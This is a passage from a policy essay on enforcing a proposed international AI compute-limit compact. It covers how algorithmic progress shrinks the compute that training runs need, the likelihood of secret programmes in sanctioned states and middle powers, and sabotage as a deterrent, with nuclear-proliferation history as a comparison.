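8.4 × log₂(10) = 8.4 × 3.32 ≈ 28 months.

The limit hasn't changed, but the dangerous model is now legal to train, subject to whatever monitoring applies below the limit. The result depends heavily on the halving time. The last row of the table uses a much higher estimate of algorithmic progress, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

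| Halving time | Yearly fall in compute needed | Months until a 10^25 model fits under 10^24 | Months until a 10^26 model fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 1.8-fold | 48 | 95 |
| 8.4 months | 2.7-fold | 28 | 56 |
| 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 15 | 30 |
| 2 months (MIRI) | 60-fold | 7 | 14 |

The two powers could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection and make the compact less popular. Lowering the limit would also not help much with detection, which gets harder as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a run needs. At the central rate of improvement, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in 28 months, about the size at which satellite searches start to be unreliable.

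A secret project would probably improve more slowly than this, for two reasons. First, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could be due to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scales, so a small project gains less from them than the average suggests. Second, the historical rate comes from years when thousands of researchers were publishing their work. If a compact restricted research everywhere, a hidden team would have to find most improvements by itself.

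If the United States and China barred everyone else from AI research but continued their own, their laboratories would keep advancing at full speed, and some of their results would leak. Other countries would therefore find such an agreement easier to cheat on, and would resent it more, than one that also restricted American and Chinese research.

Delay generally worked against countries hiding nuclear programmes, but it could help a secret AI project. At the central rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to train a given model falls about 140-fold in five years. Even if half of a stockpile's chips had failed by then, the rest could train that model in about a seventieth of the time the whole stockpile would have needed at the start. MIRI is right that outsiders' hardware would wear out, but this would protect a compact only if algorithmic progress also slowed a great deal.

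### States already under sanctions

Only a general compact would give a country a reason to hide AI work, since the other two forms leave outsiders free to develop AI. Russia, Iran and North Korea would have the least to lose by defying one. The United States already bars sales of advanced chips to all three, so threatening to cut off their chips would change little unless China also stopped supplying them.

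Russia is the most capable of the three. It has good mathematicians, plenty of electricity and companies that train their own language models, but no factory that can make advanced AI chips. It also has a veto in the Security Council and thousands of nuclear weapons, so it might not hide much. Iran has skilled engineers too, but it has been at war for much of 2026, and Israeli and American intelligence have repeatedly penetrated its nuclear programme. North Korea has few chips and little spare electricity, but its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and it would be more likely to steal a model than to train one.

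If a general compact took effect, at least one of the three would very probably (about 85%) break it within five years by starting a state programme. There is perhaps a 20% chance that one of them would train a model as good as the best that existed when the compact began, assuming that China cut off their chips and that research slowed worldwide. If China tolerated a Russian project, the chance would be closer to 45%.

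China's attitude matters because it could give Russia the kind of shelter Pakistan had in the 1980s. Washington would be similarly tempted to shelter Israel, which has excellent engineers and has benefited from American tolerance before. Narang names Saudi Arabia and Turkey as possible candidates for sheltered nuclear programmes, and the American concessions on Saudi enrichment in 2026 are consistent with that. A compact could survive a small hidden cluster in North Korea, but it would be in much more trouble if China or the United States knowingly protected a violator, because the other would have little reason to go on restraining its own friends. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance of such protection within five years, most likely in a crisis that made some ally suddenly indispensable.

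### Why most middle powers would hedge openly

Hedging accounts for 26 of the 46 choices in Narang's list, and it would probably be more common still among today's middle powers. Most are allies of the United States or sell a great deal to it. A secret AI programme would put that relationship at risk, and they might never be able to use the results openly. An unacknowledged bomb can still deter an enemy, as Israel's presumably does. A secret AI model could help a spy agency or an army, but companies and hospitals could not use it, so it would bring few of the economic benefits that most governments want from AI.

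Secrecy would also be difficult. In Germany, Japan or Canada, private companies have most of the chips and nearly all the best engineers, and their employees change jobs and talk to journalists. Brazil, by contrast, ran its parallel nuclear programme under a military government, in institutions that the armed forces controlled.

These governments could keep many useful capabilities without breaking any rules. They could train engineers on specialised models, run supervised data centres, and study the open-weight models they already had. If the compact collapsed or an ally abandoned them, they could start serious work within months. Japan has kept a similar option to build nuclear weapons for half a century. According to Narang, the United States has repeated its promise to defend Japan each time Japanese leaders have hinted at taking that option.

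MIRI's draft would remove much of this option. That would give more warning if a state broke out, but it would also leave a worried government with fewer legal ways to protect itself, and some governments might then start secret programmes. A compact that allowed generous, well-inspected hedging would probably lead to fewer secret programmes but leave more countries close to being able to break out. That seems better, because inspectors would at least know where the machines were.

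The chance that a given middle power with a secure protector would secretly train a model above the limit within five years is below 5%. The chance that at least one of the countries discussed in earlier sections would do so is about 15%, and would rise considerably if American forces left South Korea or the Gulf.

### Sabotage and force

MIRI's draft lets signatories sabotage or bomb a forbidden project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which the threat of such attacks replaces a treaty. Each country slows its AI work because it expects rivals to interfere if it gets too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call a similar idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If the threat were believable, a government might not have to carry out any sabotage.

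Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable. Each side has to be able to see and reach the others' projects, which may be possible while training takes thousands of chips, but that could change. Security at the main laboratories would have to keep out terrorists while still letting in foreign intelligence services. They rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

The scenario is mainly about rivals that can hurt each other. A middle power could not retaliate in kind against the United States and China together. That might make their threat a more effective deterrent, but it would also give the middle power another reason to want powerful AI.

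Nuclear history offers evidence of both effects. In Narang's list, Iraq moves from hedging to hiding in 1981, the year Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. In 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, Libya gives up hiding and Iran goes back to hedging. Each country was also under other pressures. Iraq was at war with Iran in 1981, and by 2003 Iran's programme had been exposed and Libya had been under sanctions for years. Narang warns that sabotage or an attack that fails to destroy a programme may make the government more determined and speed up its work. Even a successful attack need not frighten a ruler much. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power for 17 years after losing Syria's reactor to an attack in 2007.

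An attack on a data centre could be very effective before training finished, because a country cut off from chip suppliers could not easily replace the lost hardware. After training, an attack might achieve little, since the country could keep using any surviving copy of the model. Attackers would therefore want to strike early, when they knew least about what the data centre was being used for. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that no longer existed, and an AI cluster that can switch between legal and illegal work within hours would be even easier to misjudge.

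The threat would also be weaker against some countries than others. The United States and China would be very unlikely to bomb a data centre in Russia or North Korea, which could both retaliate with nuclear weapons. They could more safely attack Iran or a middle power without nuclear weapons, although most middle powers would be unlikely to build in secret. To stop a secret programme in Russia or North Korea, they would have to rely on cyberattacks and on China's willingness to cut off the supply of chips.
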